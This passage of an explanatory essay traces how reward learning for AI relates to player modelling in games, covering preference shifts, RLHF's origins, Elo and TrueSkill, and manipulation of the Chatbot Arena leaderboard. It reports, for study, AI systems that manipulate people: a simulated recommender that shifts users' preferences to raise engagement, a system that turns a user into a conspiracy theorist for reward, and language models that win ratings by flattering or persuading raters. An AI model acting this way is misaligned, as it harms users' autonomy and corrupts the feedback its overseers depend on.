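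Other methods borrow information from similar people. *P-GenRM* (2026) groups users into prototypes, much as game researchers sort people into player types, and uses these to help with new users. This will produce misleading inferences about somebody who doesn't resemble any group. *PerSPL* (2026) adds a shared pool of unjudged answers and predicts how each user would have judged them. This reduces the work for users, but any error in the first few inferences could spread to the predictions.

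Some reported accuracies are much higher, such as the 93.8% and 94.6% that *PersRM-R1* (2025) gives for two other test sets. But accuracy depends heavily on the test, and many tests don't involve real individuals' tastes. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) uses three common benchmarks. Two construct users' preferences from different aspects of answer quality, and the third simulates users by combining existing reward models. Simulated users, like bots in games, are also more consistent than people.

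If each level took two minutes, a player would need more than three hours to compare 50 pairs. By then she would be better at the game and might be tired of it.

### The same player a month later

Most of these models treat a person's preferences as fixed. Suppose a player explores in 80% of her first ten sessions and 20% of her next ten. A model that weights all the sessions equally will estimate that she explores in half of them, which is wrong for both periods. Using only her last few sessions would fix that, but then a single session played while tired would shift the estimate too much.

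A temporal player model instead tries to predict how somebody will change. *Experience Management in Multi-player Games* (2019) cites a data-driven one that Zook and Riedl proposed for difficulty adjustment in 2012. One way to build such a model is tensor factorisation. The developer arranges performance scores in a three-dimensional table, by player, type of challenge and session, then looks for a few patterns that reproduce the table when multiplied together. In the simplest case, with one pattern, the predicted score is

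score = *a* × *b* × *c*,

where *a* belongs to the player, *b* to the type of challenge and *c* to the session. Suppose that other players' records give *b* = 0.8 for archers, and *c* = 0.5 for the first session and 1 for the third. A newcomer who scores 0.36 against archers in her first session must have *a* = 0.9, so the model predicts 0.72 in her third. A DDA system could then prepare harder archers in advance instead of waiting for her to find the old ones too easy. With only one pattern, everybody improves along the same curve, but adding patterns allows for fast and slow learners.

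*Non-negative Tensor Factorization for Human Behavioral Pattern Mining in Online Games* (Sapienza, Bessi and Ferrara, 2017) applied this technique to the complete histories of about 1,000 *League of Legends* players, roughly 100,000 matches in all. It grouped players who had similar strategies and whose play had developed in similar ways. Such groups can show how people learn, but not whether their tastes have changed. A player who fights more after a month may have come to enjoy fighting, or may have stopped losing fights. Separating matches by date, as *ARC Raiders* separates them by squad size, shows that play has changed but not why.

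There is little evidence that adaptation itself changes what players like. The *World of Warcraft* expansion raised the estimated weight on advancement, but the new levels may only have let players act on a taste they already had. Cai and colleagues say that existing reward-learning benchmarks mostly capture preferences at a single moment, so they can't show a change.

An experiment could test whether adaptation changes players' tastes. A developer could randomly give half of a game's new players an adaptive version for a month and the other half a fixed version, then let everyone choose from the same set of levels. The developer would have to rule out differences in skill, for example by including levels that both groups could finish easily. If the groups still chose differently, the adaptation probably influenced their tastes.

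### Systems that change what people want

Recommender systems, which choose the videos or articles that people see, raise the same issue. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which the content shown to people influenced their preferences, but notes that the extent of unwanted influence in practice "has yet to be measured". The paper uses a simulation to study how such influence could happen.

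In the simulation, each user's preference is a direction on a circle. Users tend to pick items that match their preference, and they gradually shift towards preferences they expect the system to satisfy. Users near two points on the circle are more predictable than the rest, so a recommender can please them more reliably. One recommender maximises engagement with the next item, and another maximises long-run engagement. A third also optimises for the long run, but loses reward if its choices would not have suited the users' original preferences or those they would have developed with random recommendations. The table shows how well each recommender's choices score under three versions of the users' preferences.

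| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Original preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next item only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender got the most engagement by moving people to a part of the circle where they were easy to satisfy. A company that recorded only engagement would consider it the best of the three. The third did well in the last two columns partly because the researchers had trained it on those measures. They acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a recommender could benefit from changing preferences. It therefore shows how the problem can arise, but not how common it is.

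Carroll and colleagues suggest that companies estimate such shifts before releasing a new system, by learning from past records how users' preferences develop and then simulating the new system's effect. Like IRL, this method requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and errors in that assumption could look like changes in preferences.

### Which version of a person counts?

Even if a company could measure every change in preference perfectly, it would still have to decide which preferences to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents a person's reward as *R*<sub>θ</sub>, where θ is everything about her state of mind that affects her judgement. The AI system's actions can change both θ and the outside world. Anyone adding up the rewards over time has to choose which θ to use at each step.

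In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He would hate this at first, so the first showing scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing scores +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, converting him gives the highest total whenever there are at least three steps. Scoring by his original preferences would protect Bob, but it can fail in other cases. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, no matter how unhappy he becomes.

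Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules and find a weakness in each.

| Whose preferences count | Argument for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | She is the one having the experience | Rewards making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | She has the benefit of hindsight | Allows any influence she ends up approving of |
| The person at the start | The system gains nothing directly by changing her | Can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
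| The person as she would have become without the system | Allows for natural change | Ignores improvements that the system could help her make |
| The person at each moment, if the system leaves her natural development unchanged | Rules out influence | May permit almost no action |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | The system can't plan to change her | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
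| One version chosen as the right one | Simple, if the choice is good | Somebody has to make that choice |
| All versions, none of which may end up worse off than if the system did nothing | No version of her has grounds for complaint | Often permits only doing nothing |

On this view, standard RLHF is close to the second rule because people judge an answer after reading it. A language model can therefore get a better rating by persuading or flattering them as they read.

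The same disagreement could arise over a game played by a beginner who likes easy levels. One developer gradually introduces her to hard levels until she loves them, and another uses daily rewards until she feels she has to log in. Both have changed what she wants, and in both cases she may now prefer the game as it is. If the reward numbers are the same in both cases, a rule based on them that approves of one change must approve of the other. Most people would probably see the first as teaching and the second as manipulation, but that judgement depends on how the change came about, which the reward function leaves out. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that the influence on Bob can seem welcome if a different story is told with the same mathematics.

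They leave open the possibility that such systems can be built well. People manage to help friends and students whose values are changing without a theory of which version of those values counts, and AI systems may be able to reach similarly acceptable compromises. They also suggest letting people judge the change itself as well as its results. A game could ask the beginner whether she would like to learn to enjoy harder levels. She might later disagree with her answer, but she would at least have had a say before the game began to change her.

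## Which solutions did reward learning take from games, and which did it find for itself?

Researchers in player modelling and reward learning both ask people to compare two options, turn the answers into scores and use the scores to improve a system. The two fields may have developed this method independently or taken it from the same older work, so the similarity doesn't prove that either borrowed from the other. Citations, people who worked in both fields and researchers' accounts of their sources are better evidence of borrowing, though a citation may show only that the researchers knew of the earlier work.

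### Where the comparisons came from

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied learning from comparisons to modern neural networks. They showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a program playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot. They trained a reward model on people's choices while training the program to score well on that model. The program learned most of the tasks with between 15 minutes and five hours of human time and no access to the real score. The researchers blacked out the part of the screen that displayed it.

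They mention three projects from interactive evolution, a kind of evolutionary search in which a person chooses what survives. The earliest, from 2006, added machine learning to a design tool. The others are Picbreeder, a 2008 website for breeding pictures, and a 2016 study that bred ways of playing *Super Mario*. *Interactive Evolution and Exploration Within Latent Level-Design Space of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes the usual procedure, applied to game levels. The user picks the levels she likes from a set of 20. The program keeps those, fills the remaining places with altered or combined copies, and shows her the new set. Kenneth Stanley, who helped create Picbreeder, also co-wrote the *Galactic Arms Race* paper.

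Christiano and colleagues knew of some research on games and preferences, but they list it only as an example of using human preferences outside reinforcement learning. They say their basic approach is that of Akrour and co-workers, and that their way of collecting judgements closely follows Wilson and co-workers. Both of those groups worked on reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues cite no study of player experience, although Pedersen and colleagues had trained networks on comparisons of *Mario* levels by 2010. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) also traces RLHF to earlier work on reinforcement learning from preferences.

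Like RLHF, and unlike Picbreeder, the *Mario* studies trained a model to stand in for a person. In interactive evolution of Picbreeder's kind, a person has to judge every generation, so the search stops when she does. A reward model can predict her judgements, which is why Christiano and colleagues needed judgements on less than 1% of what the program did. The *Mario* researchers later searched for levels that their model would score highly.

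Both fields probably owe comparisons to psychology and statistics. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that an option makes a stronger impression on some occasions than on others, and that people choose whichever makes the stronger impression at the time. If the impressions vary normally around scores *s*₁ and *s*₂, with standard deviation σ, the chance of choosing the first is

P = Φ((*s*₁ − *s*₂) / (√2 σ)).

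Bradley and Terry's 1952 formula uses a logistic curve where Thurstone's uses a normal one, and the two curves have nearly the same shape. Christiano and colleagues cite Bradley and Terry but not Thurstone. The *Mario* researchers used neither formula, but their forced-choice questions belong to the same tradition of paired comparison.

Christiano and colleagues also trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. Togelius and colleagues had proposed much the same for game levels, but Christiano and colleagues describe their method as similar to one that Daniel and co-workers had published at a robotics conference. They also found that choosing clips this way made the results worse on some tasks.

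### Elo and TrueSkill

Arpad Elo developed his rating system for chess in 1959. If players A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the version now in common use gives A an expected score of

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400)).

After the game, A's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how fast ratings move. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Suppose A has 1600 points, B has 1400 and *K* is 24. A's expected score, *E*, is 0.76, so she gains about 6 points if she wins and drops about 18 if she loses.

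Training a reward model involves almost the same calculation as updating Elo ratings, because in both the adjustment after each result is proportional to how surprising that result was. Christiano and colleagues compare a difference in predicted reward to a difference in Elo points. Reward learning's main addition is to compute scores from the content of a clip or an answer, so the model can rate things that nobody has compared.

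Elo's system doesn't measure how uncertain a rating is, and it was designed for two-player games. *TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, addressed both problems for Microsoft's Xbox Live service. TrueSkill describes each player's skill by a mean and a standard deviation, which start at 25 and 8.3. It treats a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances, and counts a game as a draw if the performances are close enough.

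If one newcomer beats another and draws are impossible, the winner's mean rises to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and both standard deviations shrink to 7.2. Between two equally rated veterans with standard deviations of 1, the same result moves each mean by only about 0.13. The public rating is the mean minus three standard deviations, so players reach the top of the leaderboard only after enough games to make the estimate of their skill fairly certain.

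In tests on *Halo 2*, TrueSkill predicted the order of finish slightly better than Elo in three types of game and slightly worse in matches between small teams. Herbrich and colleagues also noticed that players treated their ratings as rewards or punishments. Some stopped playing, chose opponents carefully or cheated to protect their ratings.

### Chess ratings for chatbots

Language model developers openly borrowed skill ratings from games. In *Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) introduced a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. They wrote that they were adopting the Elo system, widely used in chess and other competitive games, and that Anthropic had also used it for language models.

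LMSYS soon changed how its site rated models. Elo's update gives recent games more weight, which suits people who improve with practice, but most language models stay the same after release, so the order of the votes should not matter. In *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS announced that it would fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once, which made the ratings much more stable. The site still reports them in Elo-style points. According to the conversion in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), one unit of Bradley-Terry score is about 174 points, so a 70% preference corresponds to a gap of 147 points.

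The website is now called Arena. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major AI lab uses it and that its paid evaluation service brings in $100 million a year at its current rate.

An Elo rating measures skill in chess, where the rules determine who won, but it measures popularity on Arena, where the winner is whichever answer a visitor preferred. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) cites Wu and Aji's finding that a single Elo score gives too much weight to fluent style compared with factual correctness. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) makes a similar criticism about honesty and safety.

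Differences near the top are also small. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the ratings for 16 to 22 November, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and two more Gemini 4 models next with 1520 and 1513. A seven-point lead means voters would prefer the first model to the second about 51% of the time.

### What goes wrong with the rankings

When leads are small, companies benefit from choosing which results to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena had let some companies test many versions of a model privately and release only the best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete there, but the private tests are documented.

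This is the problem of the best-scoring level again. With 2,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 8 points. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest-rated one would be overrated by about 16 points on average, more than the gap between first and third place in November 2026. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that this bias soon disappears because new votes keep arriving. That is correct, since another 2,000 votes would halve the bias, but a new model gets most of its publicity at launch.

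If the versions really differ, the winner is the one that Arena's voters like best. According to The Decoder, the site's operators defend this by saying that it's good to fit a model to millions of people's preferences. That is true if the votes reflect what the model's users need. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on more data from the site raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test made from Arena's own prompts, but this doesn't show that the model improved at anything else.

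In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate manipulation, using more than 100,000 real votes on 55 models. They added up to 10,000 dishonest votes to raise a chosen model's rank. One simple rule, voting for that model whenever it appeared and otherwise for the worse of the two shown, raised some models by as many as 15 places, and gains of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 votes. The votes are supposed to be anonymous, but the researchers could often tell from an answer which model had written it.

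A company could also enter extra models. The ranking follows the Borda count, in which adding an option nobody wants can change the order of the others. When Fleisig and colleagues added ten copies of one well-chosen competitor, a model rose from 19th place to fourth, though most gains were smaller. Combining all their methods raised a model by up to 45 places. Xbox players used a milder form of this manipulation when they picked their opponents carefully.

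Honest votes can also produce a misleading leaderboard if voters want different things. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry model assumes each language model has one quality score for everybody. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 votes and found that 72% of the decisive ones cancelled each other out (the abstract says nearly two thirds). This is weaker evidence of conflicting tastes than it sounds, because voters with the same tastes could produce the same figure. If each chose the better of two models 64% of the time, 36 votes in every 100 would cancel another 36, for a total of 72%.

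They also give the top model a 53% chance of beating the one ranked 50th, based on a gap of 50 points. The standard formula gives 57% for that gap, which is still a small lead.

Moondra and colleagues' comparison of languages is more convincing. Voters agreed much more within a language than across all languages. Grok-4 was in the top five overall but came last of 52 models among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. The paper interprets such differences as differences of opinion, but Grok-4 may have written worse Arabic, and Arabic and English speakers could have wanted the same thing. We can't separate what people want from what the models can do using votes alone, much as we can't separate players' taste from their skill using play logs.

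### Training by approval

A person can also reward a program while it is acting. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a system called TAMER, in which a trainer watches the program and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program learns to predict the trainer's response to each possible move and makes the move with the highest predicted approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up future rewards, but TAMER uses only the immediate one, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered the move's consequences.

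Nine people trained programs to play *Tetris*. By the third game, the programs cleared an average of 66 lines, while most of the other methods in the comparison cleared almost none. But the trainers had practised on two earlier programs, and the best of the other methods cleared more than 586,000 lines a game after 3,000 games of learning. Most trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could teach the program any more.

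In *Tetris*, trainers have time to judge each move. In a second task, driving a car out of a valley, the program acted about every 150 milliseconds, faster than people can respond. TAMER therefore divided the credit for each key press among the moves made between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. Knox and Stone also suspected that trainers raise their standards as a program improves, so that the same move earns less approval later even if the trainer's goal has not changed.

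*Deep TAMER* (2017) reports that a later version of TAMER, which used a deep neural network instead of a simple linear model, learned the Atari game *Bowling* in 15 minutes of training and mostly outscored its trainers. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes members of the public training a TAMER program to play *Infinite Mario*. The researchers took the game from a reinforcement learning competition, not from the player-experience research in which Pedersen and colleagues had used it.

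Knox and Stone took the idea of "shaping" for their method, TAMER, from animal training. They discuss robotic and simulated dogs that learned tricks by clicker training, in which the trainer clicks to signal that the animal has done well. They also cite Cobot, a program that adapted to its users' approval in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world. Stone had co-written a paper about Cobot. This connects their work to online worlds, but they cite no work on player modelling. Christiano and colleagues cite TAMER as earlier work that learned a reward function from people in much simpler settings.

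Some of these ideas then passed from reward learning to games. *MarioMix* (2021) describes a tool that shows a designer clips of *Mario* bots with different styles of play and mixes the styles to suit her choices. Earlier tools of this kind used interactive evolution, but MarioMix's creators chose interactive reinforcement learning instead.

### Matching difficulty to a machine

AI researchers also match difficulty to skill, but they do it to speed up training, which doesn't require inferring anyone's preferences. Herbrich and colleagues noticed in their work on matchmaking that the match whose result is hardest to predict also reveals the most about the players' skill.

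Training language models on maths or programming problems shows why this helps. In one common method, the model attempts each problem several times, and the reward for an attempt is its score minus the group's average score. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight attempts, this happens less than 1% of the time when the model's success rate is 50%, 43% of the time when it is 90%, and 92% of the time when it is 99%. A 2025 training method called DAPO therefore replaces problems that the model solves on every attempt or on none.

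A problem that a model solves about half the time isn't necessarily useful for training. A model that guesses on true-or-false questions will get about half of them right, and training on them may only reward lucky guesses.

In automatic environment design, a program also creates the tasks. PAIRED, published by Dennis and co-workers in 2020, has two agents attempt each new environment, such as a maze, and rewards the designer program for the difference between their scores. The designer gets no reward for a maze that both agents fail or both solve, so it does best with mazes that one agent can solve and the other cannot yet.

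Research on game-playing agents has a documented link with game research. Togelius, who helped to develop experience-driven content generation, also co-wrote a 2018 study led by Justesen, in which agents were trained on generated levels that became harder after a win and easier after a loss. This is DDA with a program as the player. No similar link is documented for the selection of maths problems for language models. Teachers have long tried to set work that is neither too easy nor too hard, so AI researchers did not need to get the idea from games.

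The rule is also easier to justify for machines than for players. Cutting and colleagues found that an even contest had no clear benefit for players' enjoyment. When training a model, the aim is faster learning, which a developer can measure directly.

### What reward learning has mostly left aside

Game logs record whether each attempt succeeded, which provides evidence of a player's skill separate from their preferences. In RLHF, the corresponding skill is the judge's ability to tell which answer is better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for it simply, by assuming that everyone answers at random 10% of the time. They also told their contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it, so that the contractors would know the game.

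*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* describes am-ELO, a 2025 method by Liu and co-workers that estimates each voter's reliability together with the models' scores. But a voter who often disagrees with the rest may be careless or may have unusual tastes, and it's impossible to tell which from the votes alone. Companies that hire judges commonly measure skill separately by including some questions with known answers, a practice that comes from crowdsourced work in general. This works only where there is a right answer, so it can check whether a judge notices an arithmetic mistake but not whether she is right to prefer a formal tone.

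Controlled tests of the assumed objective, like Cutting and colleagues' board-game experiment, are harder to find in reward learning. Most tests there start from a known reward and check whether the method recovers it or performs well on it. Christiano and colleagues did this with Atari scores, which was a sensible way to test the method but could not show whether people wanted high scores.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues are an exception, because they tested their theory of regret on human judges. Christiano and colleagues had assumed that people add up the reward in each clip, and encouraged this by telling contractors not to worry about how the program had got into its situation. If people naturally allow for the situation, as the later study suggests, some contractors may have done so anyway. Knox had developed TAMER, so the regret test came from within reward learning.

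A developer could test a finished chatbot's objective by training two versions on different kinds of judgement, such as immediate ratings and ratings given a week later. The developer would randomly assign users to one version and later ask them how the advice had turned out. OpenAI's trial of the flattering version of GPT-4o compared two versions on real users, but it measured how much users liked each version at the time.

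Players can often choose a difficulty level or switch an adjustment off, and *ARC Raiders* let them choose peaceful matches. Users of AI systems have some similar controls. A TAMER trainer can change what she rewards at any time. Many chatbots accept standing instructions about tone and length, and some companies let users opt out of having their conversations used for training. *Who Defines "Best"?* proposes that people define their own rankings of language models instead of using a single list.

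These controls mostly let people choose what a system produces or whether to contribute data. They seldom let a person decide how the system adapts to her, for example by telling a chatbot to learn from her corrections but ignore her thumbs-up. That would be hard to offer when a developer trains one model for everybody, because one person's setting would affect the others. It would be easier with a separate reward model for each person. Most software has a settings menu, so the existing controls need not have come from games, and there is no sign that they did.

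| Remedy | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing options in pairs | Common ancestor | Christiano and colleagues cite Bradley and Terry. They also cite three interactive evolution projects, but no player-experience study |
| Training a reward model on the comparisons | Found independently | Christiano and colleagues name earlier reinforcement learning papers as their sources |
| Asking about cases on which models disagree | Found independently | Christiano and colleagues compare their method with Daniel and co-workers' |
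| Elo ratings | Taken over | Zheng and colleagues say they adopted a system used in chess and other competitive games |
| Rewarding a program as it acts | Found independently, with later use in games | Knox and Stone cite animal training and Cobot, but no player modelling. *MarioMix* applies interactive reinforcement learning to game bots |
| Matching difficulty to the learner | Taken over for game-playing agents, probably found independently for language models | Togelius worked on both generated game content and adaptive levels for agents. No document links games to the choice of maths problems |
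| Estimating skill apart from preference | Taken up in part, with no known link to games | am-ELO estimates voters' reliability, as *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* describes, and companies test judges with known answers |
| Testing the assumed objective on people | Mostly not taken up | The regret study is an exception, and Knox came to it from reward learning |
| Letting people set the adaptation | Mostly not taken up | Users can set a chatbot's tone or withhold data, and *Who Defines "Best"?* proposes personal rankings, but people seldom control how a system learns from them |
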